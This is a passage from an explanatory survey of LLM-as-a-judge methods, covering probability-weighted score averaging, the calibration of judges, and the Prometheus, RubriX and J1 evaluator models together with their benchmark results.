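| A, no explanation | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.30 |
| B, no explanation | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 7 | 6.90 |
| A, after an explanation | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 7 | 6.99 |
| B, after an explanation | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 7 | 7.01 |

The most likely ratings tie in both cases. Without an explanation, the averages differ by 0.4 and favor the correct answer. After the explanation, they differ by only 0.02 and, in this example, favor the wrong one. If the explanation had identified the error, B's rating might have dropped to 4, and A would have scored higher by either method.

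Across the four judges, averaging added 7.4 points on RewardBench without an explanation and 2.3 points with one, so the explanation removed about 70% of the gain. Prometheus lost almost all of its gain (from 9.2 points to 0.3), while GPT-4o kept more than half (from 4.0 to 2.3).

### Where explanations still helped

Small models were better at picking the better of two answers when they wrote an explanation. On MT-Bench, with verdicts read from the merged probabilities, Llama was right 80.0% of the time with an explanation and 76.5% without. Prometheus was right 75.4% of the time with an explanation and 33.4% without, which is far worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a judge than rating one, so a small model gains more from the reasoning than it loses when the reasoning removes the spread in its probabilities.

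Asking the model to rate each answer in the same prompt avoided most of the problem. With this prompt and no explanation, Prometheus reached 80.9% on MT-Bench and Llama reached 81.2%. Rating the first answer before the second may serve as a small reasoning step. GPT-4o depended less on such steps. It scored 90.5% on RewardBench, its best result there, when it named the winner without an explanation, though it did slightly better on MT-Bench with an explanation (87.3% against 85.9%).

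### Other ways to compare two distributions

Wang and colleagues tested several ways to use a score distribution besides the average. A second made-up pair of answers shows how these methods differ. Answers C and D both average 7, but C gets a 7 with certainty, while D gets an 8 with probability 0.8 and a 3 with probability 0.2. The judge may give the 3 some probability because D might contain a serious mistake.

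- The median is the middle of the distribution, here 7 for C and 8 for D, so D wins.
- The probability that one rating exceeds the other also favors D. If the judge drew one rating for each answer, D would win 80% of the time and C 20%. The size of the difference doesn't matter.
- The risk-averse mean subtracts a penalty for possible low ratings. The penalty is the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean, counting ratings above the mean as zero. For D this is √(0.2 × 4²), or about 1.8, which lowers its score to 5.2. C has no penalty and wins.

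In pointwise scoring without explanations, these methods had the following accuracies on RewardBench:

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest rating | 84.0 | 72.2 |
| Median | 84.6 | 73.6 |
| Average | 88.0 | 79.3 |
| Probability that one exceeds the other | 87.8 | 78.9 |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4 | 79.9 |

The median does poorly because it is also a whole number in practice, so it ties almost as often as the most likely rating. The other three rarely tie and perform similarly. The risk-averse mean is slightly ahead on RewardBench, but on MT-Bench it gains 0.2 points for GPT-4o and loses 0.1 for Llama, so the evidence for the penalty is weak. Switching from whole-number scores to any of these three matters much more than choosing among them.

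### The conflict with Chiang and Lee's results

Chiang and Lee found that asking for an explanation improved agreement with human ratings, which seems to contradict these results. But they averaged the ratings from 20 replies per summary, and each reply could contain a different explanation, which restores the second term of the variance formula. Wang and colleagues had the judge write one explanation, always choosing the most likely next token, and averaged only over the possible ratings that followed.

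The studies also used different judges and measures. Chiang and Lee tested an older version of ChatGPT and measured Pearson correlation over a whole dataset of summaries. Accuracy on pairs, by contrast, depends only on which of two answers scores higher. An explanation could make ratings more comparable across articles without helping the judge tell two similar answers apart.

These differences could explain the conflict, but neither study shows that they do. The obvious test is to compare an average over many explanations with an average over token probabilities, using the same judge and pairs. Wang and colleagues did not run this test, and they used only one explanation prompt for each task.

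Their result also doesn't carry over to models trained to reason at length, which is a much stronger form of reasoning than giving a short explanation on request. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that these "thinking" models were more accurate than non-thinking ones, even when the non-thinking models were given examples or rubrics. On a multilingual version of RewardBench, the thinking model scored 84.45 and the non-thinking one 75.57.

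### Which models still return token probabilities

In 2026, developers often can't compute the average rating from the strongest commercial models, because the companies don't return the probabilities needed to calculate it. This also affects judges that answer yes or no to one criterion, and training rewards based on averaged ratings.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers using GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of these models, doesn't have that setting, and neither does GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. Turning reasoning off has not always been enough to get the probabilities of alternative tokens, which a weighted average needs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers using GPT-5.2 without reasoning could get the probability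 of the token the model wrote, but requests for two or more alternatives failed.

*Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025, but Google later reversed that decision. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why newer models lacked them, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that the change was intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. The reply does not cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) released in October.

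Anthropic lets developers use Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, but this compatibility layer ignores requests for token probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page. The page doesn't describe Anthropic's own interface in the same detail.

Open models are the dependable option because anyone who runs one can read its probabilities directly. With a reasoning model, though, those probabilities would still be the narrow ones that follow a single line of reasoning.

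### What repeated sampling costs

A substitute for using token probabilities is to ask for the rating many times and average the replies, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4 for G-Eval. Suppose a prompt has 1,500 tokens and the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning. Twenty samples then use 30,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. With token probabilities and no reasoning, one call would use 1,500 input tokens and one output token.

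Caching, which stores a prompt for reuse, can reduce the input cost. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store a prompt for GPT-5.6 and discounts later uses. If the discounted price were a tenth of the normal one, the prompts for all 20 calls would cost about as much as three uncached prompts. But the judge writes new reasoning in each call, and caching doesn't reduce the cost of that output.

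Taking fewer samples saves money but makes the averages noisier. For answers A and B without explanations, the averages would be tied or in the wrong order about 24% of the time with five samples each, and about 4% of the time with 20 each.

Some interfaces also restrict sampling. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns one reply per request, so 20 samples take 20 requests. Google's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a guide to configuring Gemini, notes that the latest general-use models no longer accept a temperature setting or a requested number of replies, so developers using them can't control how varied the samples are.

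Sampling does have one advantage over token probabilities for a reasoning judge, because each run can reason differently and the average then includes the disagreement between runs. An alternative that takes less compute is to compare answers directly. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by rating each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. The separate ratings tied on 59.8% of the pairs, and the direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. Where the separate ratings tied but the benchmark's labels favored one answer, direct comparison was 78.5% accurate.

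### Whether the probabilities are calibrated

A judge's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Most recent evidence suggests that judges are overconfident.

Landesberg tested this on 490 pairs by reading the probability that the judge gave the token "A" when asked which answer was better. When that probability was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but A won only 61% of those pairs. When it was below 0.2, it averaged 0.03, but A still won 31%. Asking the judge to state a probability in words worked better. Stated probabilities above 0.8 averaged 0.88, and A won 76% of those pairs. Over five ranges of probability, the average error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones.

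The confidence a model states needs to be tested separately from its token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that either can be well calibrated while the other is badly calibrated. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured the calibration of 14 models on JudgeBench, computing confidence in three ways, and diagnosed overconfidence.

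Averaging can work even when the probabilities are badly calibrated, because it only has to give the better answer a higher score, and only usually. Wang and colleagues found that averages also better predict how strongly people prefer one answer. They converted each comparison into a predicted preference between 0 and 1 and compared it with the share of human votes on MT-Bench. For GPT-4o without an explanation, the mean squared error was 0.145 with the most likely rating and 0.097 with the average.

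The spread of a score distribution is less informative. On MT-Bench, its correlation with human disagreement was only 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Llama in pointwise scoring without explanations. The spread is therefore weak evidence of whether people would agree about an answer.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes estimating a reasoning judge's confidence from its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A small linear model, trained on examples where the right verdict is known, converts these numbers into a probability that the judge is correct. This method requires no extra samples or further training of the judge, but it needs access to the hidden states, which commercial interfaces generally don't provide.

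## Prometheus: a model trained to grade by the user's rubric

G-Eval tells a general-purpose model how to grade, whereas in *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, specifically for grading. They wanted an alternative to GPT-4 because OpenAI did not publish how it worked and could change it at any time, so other researchers might be unable to repeat an evaluation. They also estimated that using GPT-4 to grade 1,000 answers from each of 16 models could cost more than $2,000. Some developers also did not want to send their models' outputs to OpenAI.

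Most cheaper evaluators measured one general quality, such as helpfulness. A developer may want to know something more specific, such as whether an answer is playful, or whether it is formal enough to send to a boss. GPT-4 could grade such qualities from a written rubric. In early experiments, Kim and colleagues found that even the largest open model they tried, with 70 billion parameters, could not grade them well.

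### How GPT-4 wrote the training data

Prometheus learned to grade from the Feedback Collection, a dataset of 100,000 graded answers. Kim and colleagues made it in four steps.

1. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand. Each one names a criterion and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5.
2. GPT-4 read four of these rubrics at a time and wrote new ones in the same form, then paraphrased them. This produced 1,000 rubrics.
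3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that a user might give a chatbot, each with a reference answer that deserves a 5.
4. For each of these 20,000 instructions, GPT-4 wrote five more answers, one for each score, along with feedback explaining the score.

The dataset has 20,000 answers at each score, so a judge gains nothing by favoring one score. GPT-4 was also prompted to write as many sentences as the reference answer had, so that a judge could not infer the score from length.

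In the last step, GPT-4 received a score and wrote an answer to match it, rather than grading an existing answer. Each label is therefore the score the answer was meant to earn, which may differ from the answer's actual quality.

This item comes from a test set that the researchers made in the same way:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it |
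| Answer to grade | A short explanation with chemical formulas and terms such as "chloroplasts" |
| Reference answer | An answer that deserves a 5 |
| Rubric | Whether a non-expert can understand the answer, with a description of each score |
| Feedback | The explanation is decent, but the terms and formulas could confuse a student |
| Score | 3 |

Prometheus receives the first four parts and writes the last two. It writes the feedback before the score, so the score can depend on the feedback. The feedback is about the particular answer, unlike G-Eval's evaluation steps. Prometheus also gave this answer a 3, although its feedback listed "oxygen" among the words a student might not know.

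Kim and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama-2-Chat on this data, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

### Results with a reference answer

The best-known result for Prometheus is a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human ratings, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. It comes from only 45 answers, each with its own rubric. A rough 95% confidence interval for Prometheus's correlation is 0.82 to 0.94, so the test can't show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 is better.

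The 45 items also included no mathematics or code. An example in the paper suggests that this omission matters. A program was supposed to count how often one word occurs in a file, but a bug made it count every word. GPT-4 identified the bug and gave the program a 3, while Prometheus judged the program correct and gave it a 5.

When the annotators compared written feedback, they preferred Prometheus's to GPT-4's in 58.6% of cases. They rejected GPT-4's mostly for being too general and Prometheus's mostly for being too critical. But specific feedback can still be wrong. In one question, a man faces a pole just after sunrise and its shadow falls to his right. He must be facing south, but the answer being graded said east. Prometheus's feedback said west. GPT-4's correctly said south, but the annotators marked it as too abstract.

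Kim and colleagues also measured Pearson correlation with GPT-4's scores on larger test sets, including Vicuna Bench, which has 80 chat prompts, and FLASK, which has 200 prompts and 12 fairly general rubrics, such as logical correctness and readability.

| Test set | Llama-2-Chat-13B | Prometheus-13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, run again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house test, new rubrics | 0.450 | 0.860 | 0.563 | 0.743 |
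| Vicuna Bench | 0.211 | 0.466 | 0.270 | 0.925 |
| MT-Bench | −0.020 | 0.473 | 0.275 | 0.952 |
| FLASK | 0.265 | 0.467 | 0.422 | 0.835 |

On the in-house test, Prometheus predicted GPT-4's labels better than GPT-4 did. Prometheus had an advantage because the labels are the target scores for which GPT-4 wrote the answers, and Prometheus was trained on 100,000 examples of answers GPT-4 had written to target scores. GPT-4 graded the answers without those examples. The rubrics in this test were new to Prometheus, but GPT-4 had written the test answers by the same procedure as the training answers.

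On the other three sets, Prometheus did much better than the model it started from but fell far short of GPT-4. Kim and colleagues suggest it fell short because the instructions in its training data are long and detailed, while those in the other sets are short. A 13-billion-parameter model they trained on FLASK's own 12 rubrics reached 0.517 on FLASK, higher than Prometheus, so training on data from the target task helped more there than training on 1,000 varied rubrics.

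The 45 items in the human test were probably easier to grade than these larger sets. If Prometheus and GPT-4 had correlations of 0.897 and 0.882 with the same human ratings, their correlation with each other on those items must have been at least 0.58. On all of MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench, it was only about 0.47.

### How much the reference answer matters

All of these correlations come from prompts that contained a reference answer. For MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench, GPT-4 wrote the references. The results are therefore little evidence of how well Prometheus would grade without a reference.

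Kim and colleagues tested the value of each part of the data by training the 7-billion-parameter model without it. These are Pearson correlations with GPT-4's scores:

| Training data | In-house test, familiar rubrics | In-house test, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No feedback, score only | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
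| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer hurt performance the most on all three tests. The Prometheus paper suggests that without a reference, a judge has to work out what a good answer would be before it can assess the one it was given. A judge that can't solve the problem probably can't grade other solutions either.

The in-house test may exaggerate the effect of removing the reference. GPT-4 had the reference answer in its prompt when it wrote the answers to be graded, so a weak answer can resemble the reference with errors added, and the judge only has to find the errors. On Vicuna Bench, where four other models wrote the answers, removing the rubric hurt performance almost as much as removing the reference.

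Kim and colleagues left out the reference in two further tests, which compared Prometheus's ratings with human preferences. HHH Alignment has 221 pairs of answers that test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The other test used the human votes from MT-Bench, including ties. Prometheus rated each answer separately. When it gave both answers in an HHH pair the same score, the researchers sampled new ratings until one answer won. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people:

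| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench votes |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 73.8% | 52.3% |
| Prometheus-13B | 79.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.7% | 57.1% |
| GPT-4 | 88.7% | 63.9% |

Training on the Feedback Collection added about five points on each test, even though the model had never trained on preferences. But Prometheus was only level with GPT-3.5 here, after being far ahead of it in the 45-item test. The missing reference could explain this, but so could the change from rating to choosing a winner.

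### Prometheus 2: two judges merged into one

The first Prometheus could only rate answers one at a time. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained Prometheus 2 to also compare two answers directly. They made the training data for comparisons from the Feedback Collection, where each instruction already had five answers with different scores. These five answers form ten pairs, and in each pair the answer with the higher score is the winner. GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the two answers in each of the 200,000 pairs.

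The obvious next step was to train one model on both kinds of data. Instead, the researchers trained one copy of a base model to rate and another copy to compare, and then merged them. Both copies have the same parameters in the same places, so software can average them one by one:

θ = α × θ_rating + (1 − α) × θ_comparing

Here θ stands for the parameters and α sets the balance between the two copies. If a parameter is 0.20 in the rating copy and 0.30 in the comparing copy, α = 0.5 gives 0.25. The released models use a variant called DARE, which did only slightly better than plain averaging. DARE randomly discards some of the changes that fine-tuning made to the base model and scales up the rest before combining the copies.

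Kim and colleagues compared this method with the alternatives on two base models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. The rating columns show the average Pearson correlation with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK. The comparing columns show average agreement with human preferences on three datasets.

| Training | 7B, rating | 7B, comparing | 8x7B, rating | 8x7B, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
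| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Rating only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Comparing only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Both at once | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Separately, then merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Compared with training on rating alone, training on both tasks at once made the models worse at rating, while merging made them better. The merged 7B model's average correlation includes 0.659 on FLASK, but the main results list 0.617. With the lower figure, the average would be 0.610, still the highest in its column. Merging improved the 7B model's comparisons less clearly. The merged model beat the jointly trained one by only 0.4 points on average and was five points worse on HHH Alignment.

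Averaging several models can improve results just by canceling their individual errors. To test for this, Kim and colleagues merged two rating models that differed only in their random starting conditions. The merged model's average correlation was 0.517, lower than the 0.539 of a single rating model. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining the two tasks, although they say they can't fully explain why merging works.

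On FLASK, the larger Prometheus 2 had a correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.449 for the first Prometheus and 0.679 for GPT-4. It also came closer to GPT-4 than the first Prometheus did at choosing between answers without a reference. It agreed with people on 85.5% of HHH Alignment pairs, compared with 91.0% for GPT-4, and on 72.0% of MT-Bench votes excluding ties, compared with 79.9%. Training Mixtral as an evaluator raised its agreement by 8.1 points on HHH Alignment, from 77.4%, but by only 0.6 points on the MT-Bench votes, from 71.4%.

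Its ratings were also less repeatable than GPT-4's. Over three runs on MT-Bench with random sampling, agreement between runs (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 for the 7B model, 0.69 for the 8x7B model and 0.83 for GPT-4. One way to reduce this noise is to calculate the average rating from the token probabilities, as Wang, Zhang and Choi did with the 7B model.

### Prometheus 2 without the reference

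Kim and colleagues also had Prometheus 2 rate answers with and without a reference, and compared its ratings with human ones. Besides FLASK, they used BiGGen Bench, which has 2,840 human ratings and a separate rubric for each item. Unlike in the earlier experiment, the models had trained with references and only lost them at test time.

| Judge | FLASK, with reference | FLASK, without | BiGGen Bench, with reference | BiGGen Bench, without |
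|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.374 | 0.331 | 0.310 | 0.305 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.545 | 0.425 | 0.455 | 0.403 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.386 | 0.377 | 0.322 | 0.320 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 0.555 | 0.411 | 0.472 | 0.424 |
| GPT-4 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.599 | 0.554 |

Every judge did worse without the reference, but on FLASK the two Prometheus models lost the most. Removing the reference cut the larger one's lead over Mixtral without the grading training from 0.17 to 0.03. At least for FLASK, much of what it had learned was how to compare an answer with a reference. On BiGGen Bench it kept about two-thirds of its lead, perhaps because rubrics written for each item already describe what a good answer contains.

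The columns without a reference answer are therefore the ones that apply to a developer who has none. Prometheus 2 still beat its base models there, but its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.40 to 0.43.

### Whether fine-tuned judges carry over to new tasks

Prometheus was trained on 1,000 rubrics so that a user could supply a new one. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the first Prometheus and three other fine-tuned judges worked outside their own test sets.

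Prometheus was not trained to pick the better of two answers. When it was asked to do so on a test with human labels, its accuracy was 29.0%. Having it rate each answer separately raised this to 45.3%, but GPT-4 reached 75.8%. The LLMBar dataset pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that only looks better, for example because it is more fluent or longer. On the dataset's four adversarial parts, the 7B Prometheus chose correctly between 17% and 33% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 was right 64% to 77% of the time.

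Huang and colleagues tested Prometheus on specific qualities such as factual accuracy and toxicity, and it did no better when they rewrote the prompt to name the quality being graded. When detecting made-up facts in answers to questions, for instance, it was 47.9% accurate with the specific prompt and 48.9% with the original. This is the most worrying result for a rubric-based judge, and the researchers conclude that fine-tuning had damaged Prometheus's ability to follow instructions. They changed the prompts only slightly, so fuller rubrics might have had more effect.

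They argue that such judges are really classifiers fitted to one dataset. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a small model that outputs a label and writes no text, on the same data as Prometheus. On the in-house test, it reached correlations of 0.835 and 0.813, close to the 0.864 and 0.869 they measured for Prometheus. This result also casts doubt on one part of the 2023 ablation, in which a model trained to give scores without feedback dropped to 0.668. Since DeBERTa did well without writing feedback, the problem may have been how that model learned to produce a score.

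Other fine-tuned judges have similar trouble. *CompassJudger-1* (2024) reports that many of them could not follow the prompt templates of other datasets, so the tests failed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (October 2026) tested judges on finding the step where an AI agent went wrong. Fine-tuned judges scored 99.7% to 100%, but they had learned to spot a cue in the data that marked the error. Changing the cue lowered their accuracy by 31 to 99 points. A high score on data like the training set therefore doesn't show that a judge checks the steps.

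The models being judged also change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on pairs of right and wrong answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. They combined three base models with three training methods, and on mathematics problems all nine judges did worse on the newer answers. Judges trained on newer answers usually did worse on older ones, so the difficulty of newer answers probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Retraining on newer answers always helped, by up to 7.6 points. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions not in their training data. Singh and colleagues did not test Prometheus, but its training answers all came from GPT-4 in 2023, so it may well have the same weakness.

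### The Prometheus family in 2026

Newer judges are often trained with reinforcement learning rather than to imitate GPT-4's feedback, but researchers still use Prometheus models as a baseline. *BoRP* (2026) chose M-Prometheus, a later multilingual version with 14 billion parameters, partly because the paper's data was in Chinese. *BoRP* ran the model without a reference answer because the data had none.

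Prometheus 2 did poorly on a very different task: grading the tool calls of AI agents, meaning which software functions an agent uses and in what order. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared judges' grades with correct grades computed by a program. Prometheus 2 scored 57% to 69% for agreement with the program, depending on the agent and the difficulty, while six general-purpose judges scored 69% to 97%. Grades unrelated to the correct ones would score about 50%. Prometheus 2's agreement with the other judges was also close to chance, with a kappa of 0.01 to 0.07.

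Reference answers help Prometheus 2 grade ordinary chat, but showing it the correct tool calls made its grading slightly worse in all 15 combinations of agent and difficulty, by two to four points. The format may explain some of the poor result. The judges had to grade four qualities as 0, 0.5 or 1, but Prometheus 2 had trained only on ratings from 1 to 5 and choices between two answers, which Kim and colleagues had listed as a limitation.

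### RubriX: scoring the rubric's levels directly

The Feedback Collection has outlasted the original model. Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, took about two-thirds of their 34,261 training examples from it, but their judge writes no feedback. RubriX converts the conversation, the answer and the criterion into one list of numbers, called an embedding, and converts the description of each rubric level into another. It then measures how closely the answer's embedding matches each level's:

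s_k = 100 × cos(f(x), g(ℓ_k))

Here x is the conversation with the answer and criterion, ℓ_k is the description of level k, and f and g are small trained networks that make the two kinds of embedding comparable. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^(s_k) by the sum of these terms over all levels. If three levels have cosines of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.49, their probabilities are 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04. RubriX can then average the levels, weighted by probability, as G-Eval does.

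Training penalizes RubriX more the further its predicted level is from the correct one. Its input has no field for a reference answer, so it is reference-free by design.

Paramasivam and Rajkumar compared RubriX with Jev, a commercial model that also returns a probability for each option without writing text, and with Qwen3-8B, the general-purpose model that RubriX builds on. On rubrics that were not in its training data, RubriX chose the exact level 75.4% of the time, against 57.1% for Jev and 49.8% for Qwen. Most of those rubrics also came from the Feedback Collection, so this test again used data similar to RubriX's training data. Still, the result suggests that a newer model can often recover GPT-4's target score without seeing a reference answer.

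The results were different when the judges were compared with human labels. Jev was the most accurate judge on six of eight sets, and RubriX on none. On SummEval, the average Spearman correlation was 0.541 for Jev, 0.483 for RubriX and 0.428 for Qwen. Paramasivam and Rajkumar recommend RubriX mainly to developers who can fine-tune it on rubrics like their own. For unfamiliar kinds of rubric, they recommend a general-purpose judge.

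RubriX's clearest advantage is speed on long rubrics. It can store the embeddings of the rubric's levels and reuse them for every answer, so each judgment takes about 28 milliseconds whatever the rubric's length. Qwen took 516 milliseconds with five levels of 3,000 tokens each, but only 32 with levels of 10 tokens, so a developer with a short rubric would save almost no time by using RubriX. The separate embeddings also reduce accuracy. RubriX never reads the answer and a level description together, which makes it a poor choice when a rubric requires the judge to check a particular fact.

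## J1 and R3: judges trained to reason before they score

Prometheus learned to grade by imitating feedback that GPT-4 had written. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta instead trained a judge with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned a reward. J1 writes its own reasoning and is rewarded only for reaching the right verdict. This requires some way to tell which verdicts are right, and most requests to a chatbot have no correct answer to check against.

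### Pairs with a known loser

Whitehouse and colleagues got around this by making 22,000 pairs of answers in which one answer should be worse because of how it was produced. About 5,000 pairs use competition problems with known answers from the MATH dataset. In these pairs, the worse answer is a model's solution that ends in the wrong result.

The other 17,000 start from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each request, a language model wrote a slightly different request and then a good answer to it. That answer served as the losing answer to the original request.

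One example is a puzzle about a table, a bag and a box in a row. In the original, the table must have the bag on its left and the box on its right, but the box must come before the bag, which is impossible. In the altered version, the order bag, box, table meets every condition. The answer "possible" is therefore correct for the altered puzzle but wrong for the original.

These labels need no human annotators, but nobody checks the ones for WildChat. If the altered request is close enough to the original, the "worse" answer may be just as good. The pairs also probably teach the judge more about spotting an answer to the wrong question than about choosing between two relevant answers, which is what people usually want from a judge of open-ended text.

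### The training loop

Training repeats four steps.

1. The judge receives a request and two answers, with instructions to reason first and then name the better answer.
2. It writes several reasoning traces for the same pair, each ending in a verdict.
3. Software gives each trace a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training algorithm makes the traces that did better than the others more likely, and the rest less likely.

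The algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It scores each trace relative to the other traces for the same pair:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge writes eight traces and six reach the right verdict. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right trace has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. If only two of the eight are right, those two get 1.73 each, so a right trace changes the model more on a hard pair than on an easy one. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the pair provides no training signal.

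The algorithm gives every token in a trace the same advantage. It doesn't identify which sentence led to the verdict or check whether the reasoning was sound.

To reduce position bias, Whitehouse and colleagues put each pair of answers into the same training batch in both orders and added a consistency reward, which the judge earns only if it is right both times. A judge that always picks the first answer would earn half of the ordinary rewards but no consistency reward. They also tried penalizing wrong verdicts and rewarding correct formatting, but neither helped the 8-billion-parameter judge. Its average score over five test sets fell from 61.8 to 60.4 with the penalty and to 61.0 with the formatting reward.

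### Rating one answer after training on pairs

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version, although they had no ratings to train it on. They had the judge rate the two answers in each pair separately, from 0 to 10 with decimals allowed. If the better answer got the higher rating, both traces received a reward of 1.

This judge can't have position bias because it rates each answer separately. It can still rate the worse answer higher, or give both the same rating. The table compares it with pairwise judges on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs of responses to questions with checkable answers. All figures are percentages.

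| Judge | Pairwise, right in one order | Pairwise, right in both orders | Pairwise, verdict flips | Pointwise, right | Pointwise, ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-70B | 72.9 | 61.2 | 21.9 | 65.0 | 13.7 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 74.6 | 65.2 | 14.5 | 69.3 | 13.0 |
| J1-Qwen-32B, trained on both tasks | 76.8 | 67.0 | 17.0 | 70.6 | 10.5 |

Even after training on both answer orders, the 70B pairwise judge changed its verdict on more than a fifth of pairs when the answers swapped places.

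The pointwise judges look better than the pairwise judges if a pairwise judge has to be right in both orders, and worse if one order is enough. Much of this difference comes from how each measure treats uncertainty. If a tie counts as half a point, the pointwise judges score 71.9, 75.8 and 75.9, within about a point of the pairwise judges' accuracy in one order. The pointwise format mostly turns verdicts that flip with the order into ties, which makes the uncertainty visible but doesn't reduce confident mistakes. The 70B pointwise judge preferred the wrong answer in 21.3% of pairs, while the 70B pairwise judge was wrong in both orders in about 16%.

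Both formats usually gave high ratings, between 8 and 10, but the gap between the better and the worse answer was larger when the judge rated them together. The pointwise reward depends only on which rating is higher, so ratings of 8.1 and 8.0 get the same reward as ratings of 9 and 2. This training doesn't give an 8 a fixed meaning, so the ratings are better suited to ranking answers to one prompt than to deciding whether an answer is good enough.

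A single trace narrows the score distribution, so averaging the ratings from several traces is a natural remedy. It reduced ties and improved accuracy for both the 8B and the 70B judge. Training on both tasks at once also helped J1, but it made Prometheus 2 worse at rating than training on rating alone did.

### J1 on JudgeBench

On JudgeBench, where style offers few clues, Whitehouse and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the right response in both orders of presentation. A judge guessing at random each time would do this for 25% of pairs.

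| Judge | Right in both orders |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, before training | 48.6% |
| Llama-70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 46.0% |
| EvalPlanner-Llama-70B | 56.6% |
| J1-Llama-70B | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 70.8% |
| J1-Qwen-32B, trained on both tasks | 71.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 75.7% |

J1's training raised Llama's score by 11.4 points. The distilled model is a Llama model trained to imitate 800,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It did slightly worse here than ordinary Llama, so learning to write long reasoning was not enough. Llama seems to have learned something about judging from J1's reward for correct verdicts that the distilled model did not learn from imitation.

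EvalPlanner is an earlier judge trained on the same kind of pairs as J1. It learned from good and bad reasoning traces collected in advance, while J1 kept generating new traces as it improved. J1 judged 12 more pairs correctly than EvalPlanner out of 350, which is modest evidence for J1's training method.

J1's training helped Qwen3-32B, which could already reason at length, judge only two more pairs correctly out of 350. Even without that training, Qwen beat the J1-trained Llama judge, which has more than twice as many parameters.

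### What J1 writes

In its reasoning, J1 usually names criteria and compares the answers, and it often works out its own reference answer. In one example, the task is to add up the sums of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. J1 calculates 105, because each number appears in five subsets and the six numbers add up to 21. It then confirms that the first answer is 105 and finds an addition error in the second.

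J1's prompt included instructions for most of these habits, although Whitehouse and colleagues describe them as things J1 learned. The instructions were to state the criteria, compare the answers in detail and write a reference answer where helpful. J1 also rechecks its first assessment, which was not in the instructions, so that habit is better evidence of learning.

J1 can reach the right verdict with a wrong explanation. In another example, two answers give the area of an isosceles right triangle whose hypotenuse has length √52. The correct area is 13. The wrong answer multiplies half the hypotenuse by one of the legs, as if the leg were the height, and then incorrectly simplifies the product to 26. J1 picks the right answer and notices both mistakes, but calls the bad simplification the key error. Correcting only the simplification would give about 18.4, which is still wrong. The reward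 depends only on the verdict, so training would have reinforced this explanation along with the sound parts of the trace.

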